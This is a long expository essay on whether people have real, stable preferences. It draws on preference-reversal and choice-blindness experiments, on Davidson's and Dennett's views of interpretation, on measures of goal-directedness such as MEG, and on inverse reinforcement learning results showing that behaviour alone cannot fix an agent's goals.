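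Thoma argues mainly against using a theory of rationality to fill in preferences that a person doesn't have. She grants that everyone ought to have precise and consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that someone who lacks them has a precise preference for us to measure. Similarly, a law may require every child to have a name, but a registrar can't look up a name the parents haven't chosen.

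She gives the example of someone who is choosing between three flats:

C: small, medium commute, close to nature
D: medium size, short commute, far from nature
E: large, long commute, medium distance from nature.

If this person compares two flats at a time and takes the one with more advantages, she will prefer D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She will prefer E to D because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. The passenger could have arrived at his circle of cities in the same way. She ought to change at least one of these preferences, but her wishes for space, a short commute and nature may not determine which.

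We can't call her indifferent either. If C and D were exactly equal to her, adding one square metre to D would make her prefer it, but people who can't decide between two flats usually still can't after so small a change. Vague wishes raise a similar problem. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, although replacing all the fixtures might. Someone who wants a tasteful flat may therefore not care about any single replacement and still prefer the flat with every fixture replaced to the original.

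A person without a settled ranking of flats or dishes may still have goals. In her 2021 paper, Thoma takes a person's interests to lie in their desires for features of the options, such as taste, cost and healthiness. On her account, people work out a ranking of the options from these desires when they have to choose. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth makes a mistake by her own standards if she refuses a mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat. But if she has to choose between two tasty snacks, one healthy but expensive and the other cheap but unhealthy, there may be no answer to which would serve her better. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule because it can leave such pairs unranked.

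Abrahamson, in *Permissible preference purification* (2024), accepts for the sake of argument that some true preferences depend on context, but would still use true preferences to judge what is good for people. Economists would have to find out why a choice changed with its context, and the cause would determine whether they may correct it. If Joe misses the fruit because a pillar hides it, correcting his choice seems reasonable. If he wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones, there is nothing to correct. The display of cakes is harder to classify. It changes how much attention he gives each dish, and the same process leads him to the cake in one layout and the fruit in another, so knowing the cause doesn't tell us which choice to correct.

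### Answers that depend on how one asks

Hausman also suggested that researchers could discover people's preferences by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues replied that it is often unclear which presentation is unbiased, and gave the example of preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had demonstrated in 1971. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. The safer bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did so every time they chose the safer bet.

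Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among people gambling their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect, and designed their own in 1979 to get rid of it, but their subjects reversed their preferences too. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

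A person might still have a true ranking that one of the two methods distorts. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that most reversals occurred because people overpriced the long shots. They counted a bet as overpriced when a person named a price for it but later chose a smaller sum over the bet. The price conflicts with the choice, but we can call the price the error only if we treat choices as better evidence of the true ranking.

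Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) tried to change people's valuations with a number unrelated to the goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote the last two digits of his social security number as a dollar price, said whether he would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most he would pay for it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. The students seem to have had settled views about which product in each pair was better, but not about what either was worth in dollars.

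The same researchers played people an unpleasant sound, asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents or for 50 cents, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated this experiment in 2014, the first number had a much weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis also found only very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. So the original figures probably overstate how easily an irrelevant number changes what people will pay.

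### Choice blindness

In a 2005 experiment, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed at once in only 13% of these trials, and including those who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. Many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

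The pairs of faces were fairly similar, and the choice had no consequences. In a later supermarket test, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, and then unknowingly sampled the other one while explaining their choice. They detected at most a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. People would presumably notice if they asked for a house in Berkeley and got one in San Jose. The experiments still give reason to distrust explanations of small choices, including the passenger's account of why he took the last taxi.

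The false feedback can also affect later choices. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues, including Nick Chater, asked people to choose between the same faces again. People who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Their new preference apparently came partly from the false feedback about their earlier choice.

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Chater drew the much broader conclusion that the mind has no hidden depths. He argued that when we ask someone what he wants, he makes up an answer, although it feels to him as if he is looking one up. Chater compared this to asking what Anna Karenina really felt when she threw herself under the train. There is nothing to find out about her beyond what is in Tolstoy's novel. If the passenger is like her in this respect, the question of whether he really wants the cities or the taxi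 rides may have no answer.

But an answer worked out on the spot can still be right. Few people remember the product of 17 and 24, but anyone who multiplies correctly will get 408. A person's desires could likewise fix his preference before he has worked it out. The more serious evidence against hidden preferences is that different ways of asking give different answers, as they did with the bets. That evidence comes mostly from gambles, prices and unfamiliar choices, and doesn't show that a mother has to make up an answer when we ask whether she wants her child to live. Chater himself thinks that people improvise by using what they thought and did before as precedents, so their tastes could last for years even if they have no hidden preferences.

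### Whether experience uncovers preferences

Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. His discovered preference hypothesis is that choices are impulsive and erratic at first, and become more consistent as people repeat a task and learn from the results. Kahneman objected that this attributes a latent rationality to people whose behaviour doesn't show it.

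Some evidence supports Plott. At a sports-card show, List gave people one of two souvenirs at random and let them swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference to how much they liked it, about half should have swapped. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. Visitors who traded often were also more willing to swap. The gap between buying and selling prices for the coffee mugs may therefore shrink with experience.

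Experience could also create the preferences it seems to uncover. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden (2003) ran repeated auctions to compare these explanations, and found signs that people's bids moved towards the market prices they had just seen. A person who was only discovering his own tastes would have no obvious reason to follow other people's bids. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had groups bid against each other for payment to listen to unpleasant sounds. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with a high number continued to ask for more than those that had started with a low one.

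Suppose the passenger stops circling after fifty rides and settles in San Jose. Plott could say the passenger has discovered which city he likes best, and Chater could say he has formed a habit. If Plott is right and we could start many similar passengers in different cities, we would expect most of them to end up in San Jose. If they were forming their preferences as they went, we would expect more of them to settle wherever they happened to have a good first week.

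Long-term studies give mixed evidence on how stable tastes are. Over two years, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger studied how about 1,400 people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The overall pattern of choices barely changed, and individuals' choices in one year predicted their choices in the next, although some people changed considerably. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them six months later. A general willingness to take risks, estimated mainly from what people said about themselves, was highly stable and related to real behaviour such as smoking. But people's answers about themselves were only weakly related to how they chose between gambles for money. A person can evidently have a lasting attitude to risk that does little to predict which of two bets they will take.

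### Stable goals and improvised ones

If people already have some preferences and build others only when they need them, we can't give one answer for all of the passenger's choices. He may have wanted for years to live near his sister and to avoid wasting money, but have no ranking of the three cities until a driver asks where he wants to go. He makes a mistake if he pays $30 for a ride he could have had for $20, because he would rather keep the $10 whatever the drivers are shouting. But if his other wishes don't favour any of the cities, we can't say he went to the wrong one.

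We can find out which of his wishes are stable by varying things that shouldn't affect them. He could choose between cities on different days, set a price on a ticket to each, and compare them when he is hungry and again after lunch. If he picks San Jose every time, it is reasonable to say that he wanted to be there before we asked. If his answer changes with the method, we would need a further reason to call one answer his real preference, and there may be none. Many of his wishes will probably fall in between, perhaps surviving a change of wording but not a change of mood. We can predict more of his behaviour from wishes that survive more of these changes.

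## The view that having a goal is a matter of degree

Some philosophers think that identifying someone's wishes is only a matter of predicting his behaviour. On this view, a wish is real to the extent that it helps us predict what he does, so the question "does the passenger really want to be in San Jose?" may have no yes-or-no answer. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions. Both thought that people have beliefs and desires, but neither expected a desire to be a separate item in the head. They held that we ascribe beliefs and desires to a whole person, many at a time, on the evidence of what he says and does.

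### Why some rationality comes first

Suppose we see the passenger get into a taxi with a Berkeley sign and know nothing else about him. He may want to go to Berkeley and trust the sign, or he may want to go to San Jose and think the sign is out of date. We can't work out what he wants without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume that a person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the things around him. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* labels its two halves coherence and correspondence.

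In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) applies the assumption to a speaker whose language we don't know. If the speaker tends to accept a sentence when the coffee is ready and reject it when it isn't, we can guess that the sentence means the coffee is ready. This guess assumes that he is usually right about whether the coffee is ready. If he could be wrong every time, we couldn't use his answers to work out what the sentence meant.

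Davidson thought that a creature has beliefs and desires only if most of them fit together. Suppose we try to describe a passenger who is irrational about everything. We say he wants to be in Berkeley, but he avoids every taxi he believes is going there, is sorry when he arrives and is relieved when he leaves. We now have more reason to say he dislikes Berkeley, which would make his behaviour sensible. If no other desire fitted his behaviour any better, we would have no reason to say he wanted anything. *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* describes the view that thought requires rationality as widely accepted, though it has critics.

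A single failure is different, because we can work out what the person wanted from the rest of what he does. Davidson borrows a case from Freud about a man who trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he worries that it may stick out of the hedge, so he goes back and returns it to the path. Everything he does makes sense given what he wants and believes. Davidson then supposes that the man thinks the trip back isn't worth his time, all things considered, and makes it anyway. Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", and here we can say that the man acts against his own judgement only because we can make sense of so much else about him.

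Davidson suggests that this can happen because the mind has partly independent parts, so that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. The man's worry about the branch may cause him to ignore his judgement about the trip without giving him a reason to do so. But such explanations are hard to get right, because if we explain too well why he went back, the trip looks rational after all, and if we put too much down to incoherence, we lose the background of coherence that allowed us to call the trip a mistake.

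Davidson can allow the passenger's circular preferences because they are a small failure in a man who knows where the taxis stop, what they charge and which city he is in. The principle of charity still requires us to look for a reading on which he is consistent, such as that he likes taxis, but it doesn't specify how hard we should look.

An interpreter also has to use his own standards of what makes sense, so two interpreters may read the same person differently. Davidson's reply, as Marcia Cavell summarises it in her introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, is that this would make their readings subjective only if we had some other idea of what a person's desires are really like. Thinking of desires as brain states doesn't give us one, if Davidson is right in *The Material Mind*. He imagines that scientists build an artificial man, Art, who matches a human being in every physical detail.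 They can predict all his movements from physics, but to find out whether he is angry, or believes that Beethoven died in Vienna, they still have to watch what he does and interpret it as they would for anyone else. Davidson accepts that two people can't differ in their desires without differing physically, but he denies that we could learn which desires they have from physics alone.

### Goals as patterns

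Davidson doesn't give a way to measure how well a set of desires fits someone, but Dennett came closer. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. If we throw a brick at a man, we can predict that he will duck, because he sees it coming and doesn't want to be hit. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves to his muscles.

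In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a description true of someone by comparing it to a compressed picture. He prints a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which gives five black bars. He then adds noise by changing some dots at random. We could send someone an exact copy by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. If the rule and exceptions take fewer bits, the bars are a real pattern in the frame, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

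The number of bits the rule saves depends on the noise. If each dot has a 1% chance of being wrong, the best code needs about 73 bits on average for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730, and at 50% it needs all 900, so the rule saves nothing and the bars have disappeared. No single level of noise separates a clear pattern from a faint one.

A goal works like the rule for the bars. It gives a short description of many choices, and we treat the choices that don't fit as noise. Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which engineers can't do without even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. His contrasting example is the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which he can define just as exactly but which nobody has any use for.

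### Three offers to the passenger

We can use the same method to compare two accounts of the passenger. Suppose we make him thirty offers. Ten are for a free train to the next city in his circle, and ten are for a $30 taxi ride round the block. The other ten are for his usual taxi, and with these we remind him that he may stay put. He refuses nine of the trains, accepts eight of the trips round the block and takes all ten of the usual rides.

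Listing his thirty answers takes 30 bits. If we say that he likes riding in taxis, we get 27 of them right. Stating the number of exceptions and which ones they are takes about 17 bits, which leaves 13 to describe the goal. If we say instead that he wants to be in the cities, we get only 13 right, and the exceptions alone take about 32 bits, more than the full list of answers. Thirteen bits is not much room to describe a goal, but with 300 offers and the same rate of exceptions we would have about 150, and the goal would take no longer to describe.

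If he had stayed put whenever we reminded him that he could, both accounts would have failed on those ten offers, and we might suspect that he had kept riding out of habit.

Redescribing choices by adding a new goal after every surprise does not keep the description short. A utility function made to fit all thirty answers takes 30 bits to write down. Dennett makes the same point about giving each frame its own name. A name looks short, but a system with a different name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long.

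The results might also be less clear. Suppose the passenger gets 100 offers, of which 80 are usual rides, 10 are trains and 10 are trips round the block. He takes all the usual rides, half of the trains and half of the trips round the block. Each account now correctly predicts 90 of his choices, and so does a third, that he just wants to keep moving. The city and taxi accounts make opposite predictions about all 20 unusual offers, so boarding a train gets him what he wants on the city account but is a mistake on the taxi account.

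Dennett thinks there may be nothing further to discover in such a case. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Both make money in the long run, although they sometimes bet against each other. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett says that if neither can find a pattern in his own failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she really believed and wanted.

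Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks this understates the rivalry, because the choice of scale never changes what weather anyone expects. *Real Patterns* also mentions a case from Dennett's earlier work in which two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the stance, also accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

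Some interpretations are still better than others. An interpretation fails if its defender has to claim that Ella fired the gun because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then has to invent a reason for that belief too.

### Whether a useful description has to be true of something

A realist will object that a description can be useful to an observer without matching anything in the person. Dennett attributes this position to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who, he says, thinks beliefs are real only if they are also structures in the brain. On this view, a person's behaviour is a blurred copy of a clean process inside him, as the frames are clean bars with noise on top. The objection has some force for the two thermostats, since we predict both equally well by saying they aim at 22 degrees, although only one has a dial.

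Dennett answers with a second set of frames. He starts with loose clusters of dots that have no edges, then repeatedly picks a group of three dots at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. This produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although the frames were not made from clean bars. He suggests that our desires may look definite for a similar reason, because we describe something much messier in separate words. The edges in the new frames are more often a dot out of place than those in the old ones, but he thinks it can be reasonable to ignore this slight difference and call both patterns bars.

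That seems right for predicting the next dot, but it is less satisfactory for deciding whether a dot is a mistake. In the original frames, a white dot inside a black bar is plainly an error, because the program's rule required black there and the noise changed it. In the new frames, no rule required black, so the white dot is an exception to our description but not a departure from anything that produced the frame. If the passenger is like the new frames, we can predict what he does by saying that he wants to be in the cities, but a ride round the block needn't go against anything in him.

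The observer also decides which pattern to use, as Dennett grants. Jones may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions because it lets him place more bets, while Brown does more work for greater accuracy. Dennett can still say that the patterns themselves don't depend on either man. He points out that astrologers see patterns too, but that people get rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

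This is a good reply to someone who thinks all goals depend on the observer, but it doesn't help the passenger's wife, who wants to know whether to hide his wallet. If the account based on cities and the one based on taxis predict him equally well, then which of his choices count as mistakes depends on which account the observer finds more convenient. The division between goal and error should not depend on who is judging. Dennett could say that there is no division to find in this case. On his view, the passenger could then have goals even if there isn't always a fact about when he fails to reach them.

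### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the machine learning researchers MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is. They start from Dennett's claim that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U than by supposing that it chooses at random.

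To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they compare the system with models at every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, the model is the most random policy that achieves it. If π is the system's actual policy, its score is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the models, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision. π′(D) is the model's probability for the choice the system made, given what the system could observe. E_π is the average over what the system does.

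Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the models go towards the cheese with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)),

where β measures how reliably a model takes the better option. The model that predicts the mouse best also has a probability of 0.8, which makes β equal to log 2. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this model is

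0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0.

The score is closely related to Dennett's compression. Dividing 0.19 by log 2 gives 0.28, the number of bits per choice we save by using this model to describe the mouse's behaviour, or about 28 bits over 100 choices. But the score doesn't count the bits needed to describe the utility function itself. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative, which raises the question of whether a function's simplicity is evidence that it describes what someone wants.

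They also tried the measure on simulated agents in a grid of forty squares, where an agent had to cross to a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agents act at random more often, the score fell towards zero, as it should. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it.

### What the score leaves open about error

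A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting cheese, because the best model has a negative β, which makes it favour the worse option. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. With either sign, the score fits both a mouse that hates cheese and usually avoids it and a mouse that loves cheese and usually goes the wrong way. Likewise, if the passenger takes a taxi over a train four times out of five, the score fits both a man who likes taxis and a man who likes trains but usually chooses wrongly.

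The score doesn't separate strong preferences from careful choices either. If we double the utility of everything and halve β, the model predicts the same choices. A passenger who takes the train one time in five may slightly prefer taxis and choose with care, or strongly prefer them and choose carelessly. It is natural to call all his train rides mistakes only in the second case.

A narrow goal can also score higher than the true one. In the experiment with larger goals, the agents took the shortest route, so they looked as if they wanted only the nearest goal squares. Similarly, a passenger who would be happy in any of the three cities, but always goes to the closest, will score well for wanting to be in that city. The researcher has to decide in advance which outcomes to consider, because any agent that never varies its choices gets the highest possible score for wanting to perform exactly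 the actions it performs, which is the relabelled outcome again.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind is objective, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They note that if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse scores zero whatever it does, so a low score needn't mean that it has no interest in cheese. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would settle for cheese tomorrow. These are fair questions, but we can answer some of them by swapping one piece of cheese for another, or feeding the mouse first, and seeing whether it still runs. Their argument is stronger for goals that no feasible test could tell apart.

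Later measures are meant to exclude particular kinds of failure from the score. Tom Everitt, who had worked on MEG, proposed one in 2025 with other colleagues. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers first test what an agent is able to do and then work out the best it could do with those abilities. An agent that falls short only because it lacks an ability then no longer looks indifferent to the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, for language models, this measure gives different results from measuring performance alone. The measure shows how fully an agent uses its abilities on a task that somebody has already chosen, so it can't show whether the passenger is trying to reach a city or enjoy a ride.

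The 2026 paper assesses behaviour relative to an agent's beliefs as well as the facts. Suppose a mouse always goes left because it believes the cheese is there. If the cheese is on the left only half the time, the mouse gets a MEG score of 0 for wanting cheese, the same as a mouse that wanders at random. Scored by its own beliefs, it heads for the cheese every time and gets the full 0.69. The second score is the better guide to what the mouse wants, but we can't calculate it without knowing what the mouse believes. Someone who has only watched it go left can't tell whether it has a false belief about the cheese or simply likes going left. To find out, they could let it see the cheese on the right, since a mouse that was only mistaken should then turn round.

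## What behaviour alone can prove about goals

Showing the mouse the cheese helps only if we assume a mouse that wants cheese will go towards it. A mouse that hated cheese and always made the worst choice it could would also turn round. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour fits any goal if nothing limits how badly the agent may pursue it. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple.

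### What stays unclear even if the chooser is perfect

Computer scientists already knew a milder version of the problem. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The answer is a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell hoped reward functions would help explain how people and animals learn, and let machines learn a task from an expert. But more than one reward function fits what the expert does, even if the expert always chooses perfectly.

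Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the passenger values a taxi ride at 1 and staying put at 0. If we double both numbers and add ten, the values become 12 and 10, and he will make the same choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial, since both sets of values rank everything in the same way.

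They call the other kind experimental, because it arises when we have watched the agent in too few environments. Suppose the passenger discounts pleasure and displeasure by 10% for each hour of delay. He gets 9 units of pleasure from boarding the taxi to San Jose, but at the end of each hour there he loses 1 unit if he stays or 10 if he leaves. Valued at the time of boarding, the loss from leaving after an hour is 9 units, and the losses from staying forever also add up to 9. Either way, they cancel the pleasure of boarding, so he behaves exactly like a man with no such feelings about San Jose. But if the San Jose taxi started going to Berkeley instead, he would get the 9 units without the later losses, so he would be keener to board than the other man.

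*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for a standard model of a slightly random chooser. In a single environment, adjustments of this type are the only ambiguity left. No amount of data from that environment removes them, but changing the environment can. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who may put the agent in any environment can find its reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from the harmless rescaling. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Researchers still face the problem when several agents respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that even infinite data generally isn't enough to recover their complete rewards, and it also has the observer vary the environment.

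Varying the options may not be enough if people care about which options they have, like the man who split a prize to avoid feeling guilty. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Köszegi and Rabin (2007) give the extreme case of a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. No choice she makes could show this, and they say we should use common sense and assume that nobody is like her.

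### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people choose perfectly. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. His policy, π, says what he does in every situation. His reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. His planner, p, is a rule that takes in a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all his good reasoning as well as his biases and limits. A planner and a reward function together are a decomposition of his policy if

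p(R) = π.

They also suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations he never meets. The observer would therefore learn nothing by watching him for longer.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. We can therefore explain the same behaviour with any goal by choosing a suitable planner, which may be irrational, or with almost any planner by choosing a suitable goal.

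Suppose that in each city the passenger can take the next taxi round the circle or stay put, and always takes the taxi. Three quite different men would do this:

The taxi-lover, the man with no goal and the taxi-hater all take the taxi. The taxi-lover values a ride at 1 and staying put at 0, and chooses the option with the higher value. The man with no goal values both at 0, and takes the next taxi regardless of the values. The taxi-hater values a ride at −1 and staying put at 0, and chooses the option with the lower value.

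Offering him a free train doesn't help. Earlier, a refusal was evidence that he wanted taxi rides rather than the cities, but only because we assumed he chooses sensibly. If the taxi-hater finds a taxi ride worse than the train, he will refuse the train for that reason. The man with no goal will refuse it if his fixed routine includes refusing trains.

Asking him what he wants doesn't help either, since his answers are part of his policy. The taxi-hater will tell us he loves taxis if that answer is most likely to get him more rides.

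The same result holds if the observer thinks in probabilities. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 90% chance that the passenger is a taxi-lover, a 9% chance that he has no goal and a 1% chance that he is a taxi-hater. All three explanations predict each ride with certainty, so after a thousand rides our probabilities will be unchanged. We are right to think the taxi-hater explanation absurd, but the rides gave us no evidence against it.

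Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because Hume's claim is about values, while whether the passenger wants taxis may be an ordinary fact about him that his behaviour doesn't reveal. The sealed thermostat's dial was set to either 20 or 22, even though nobody could tell which from the temperature of the room. The theorem limits what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour, whether or not that person has a definite goal.

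### How much a wrong guess can cost

Suppose the passenger's wife plans ten hours for him, choosing a taxi or home for each hour. An hour in a taxi is worth 1 to a taxi-lover, and an hour at home is worth −1. For a taxi-hater, the values are reversed. If she books ten taxis, a taxi-lover has the best possible day, but a taxi-hater gets −10 when he could have had 10. If she books five, he gets 0 either way, which is 10 less than he could have had. Any other number risks a larger shortfall, because the shortfalls for a taxi-lover and a taxi-hater always add up to 20.

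The loss from following a policy π, compared with the best policy for the reward function R, is its regret:

Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy for R) − (value of π for R).

Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for a machine that can't trust the rewards it observes, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a helper who doesn't know what someone wants. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

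max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The proof generalises the example. Take a reward function R for which the best policy is worth M and the worst is worth m. If π is worth g under R, its regret is M − g. If the person's real reward function is −R, the best he could get is −m and he gets −g, so the regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

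In the worst case, she can expect to lose at least half. If the passenger's tastes can also depend on the time of day, he may want the opposite of her plan in every hour, and he then loses all 20. Letting him choose for himself isn't safe either, since a passenger who hates taxis would spend all ten hours in them.

The bound is still a weak reason for despair, because it concerns the worst case, however unlikely that case is. If the wife thinks there is a 1% chance that her husband is a taxi-hater and a 99% chance that he is a taxi-lover, booking ten taxis has an expected regret of only 0.2. However, she can't infer those probabilities from his behaviour.

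### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

When rival theories fit all the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, gives the example of invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts it will move. Any experiment that counted against the angels would also count against general relativity, but we leave the angels out because they add nothing. We might hope to dismiss the taxi-hater in the same way.

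To see whether this works, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Suppose the shortest program for the simplest decomposition of the passenger's policy is a million bits long. Adding a few instructions turns it into a program for the man with no goal. The new program applies the planner to the reward function to get the policy, then sets every reward to zero and writes a planner that follows that policy whatever the reward. If these instructions take 100 bits, the shortest program for the man with no goal is at most 1,000,100 bits long, so this explanation is almost as simple as the simplest one.

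The programs for the taxi-lover and the taxi-hater are about as short. For the taxi-lover, a program that already contains the policy can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest reward. For the taxi-hater, it changes the sign of the rewards and the planner picks the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three decompositions degenerate. None of them adds any information about the passenger beyond the list of what he does.

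Changing signs also works on a sensible decomposition. Suppose the passenger really wants to be near his sister and sometimes misreads the signs on taxis. Define the reverse of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A man who wants to be far from his sister, but whose planner gets everything backwards, behaves exactly like a man who wants to be near her and plans well. The descriptions of the two men differ in length by only a few bits, since picking the lowest number is no harder to program than picking the highest.

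Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the man with no goal, because he takes hardly any longer to simulate than the policy itself. Limiting only the goal's complexity doesn't exclude him either, because having no goal is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the taxi-lover. If we require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex, we can still describe a passenger who has no goal on weekdays and loves taxis at weekends.

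A stricter rule would require a planner to respond to goals, so that a man with different wishes would behave differently. This excludes the man with no goal but not the taxi-lover, whose planner responds perfectly to any reward function by always picking the option with the highest reward. His reward function again relabels the outcome, assigning 1 to whatever he does, which makes all his choices rational.

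The same tricks seem to work against physics, since we could describe the universe as starting from nothing and obeying a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that physicists who want predictions can use either of two theories that always predict the same thing. Someone who wants to help the passenger can't treat the taxi-lover and the taxi-hater as interchangeable, because the first would be grateful for a book of taxi vouchers and the second would be miserable. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related contrast with Dennett, who ascribes goals to people to predict what they will do. An observer may instead ascribe goals to people to help satisfy those goals, and the best description for prediction needn't be the best for helping.

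### What is proved and what is only argued

The result about degenerate decompositions depends on the programming language. A language could encode the passenger's sensible decomposition as the single digit 0 and require a million digits for every other, which would make the sensible one by far the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the operations described above take a small amount of code, c. This makes the result partly true by definition. But the operations are very basic, and ordinary programming languages need only a few lines for them. Someone who picked a special language to make the sensible decomposition short would be adding their own view of what is sensible, which is the kind of assumption that simplicity was supposed to replace.

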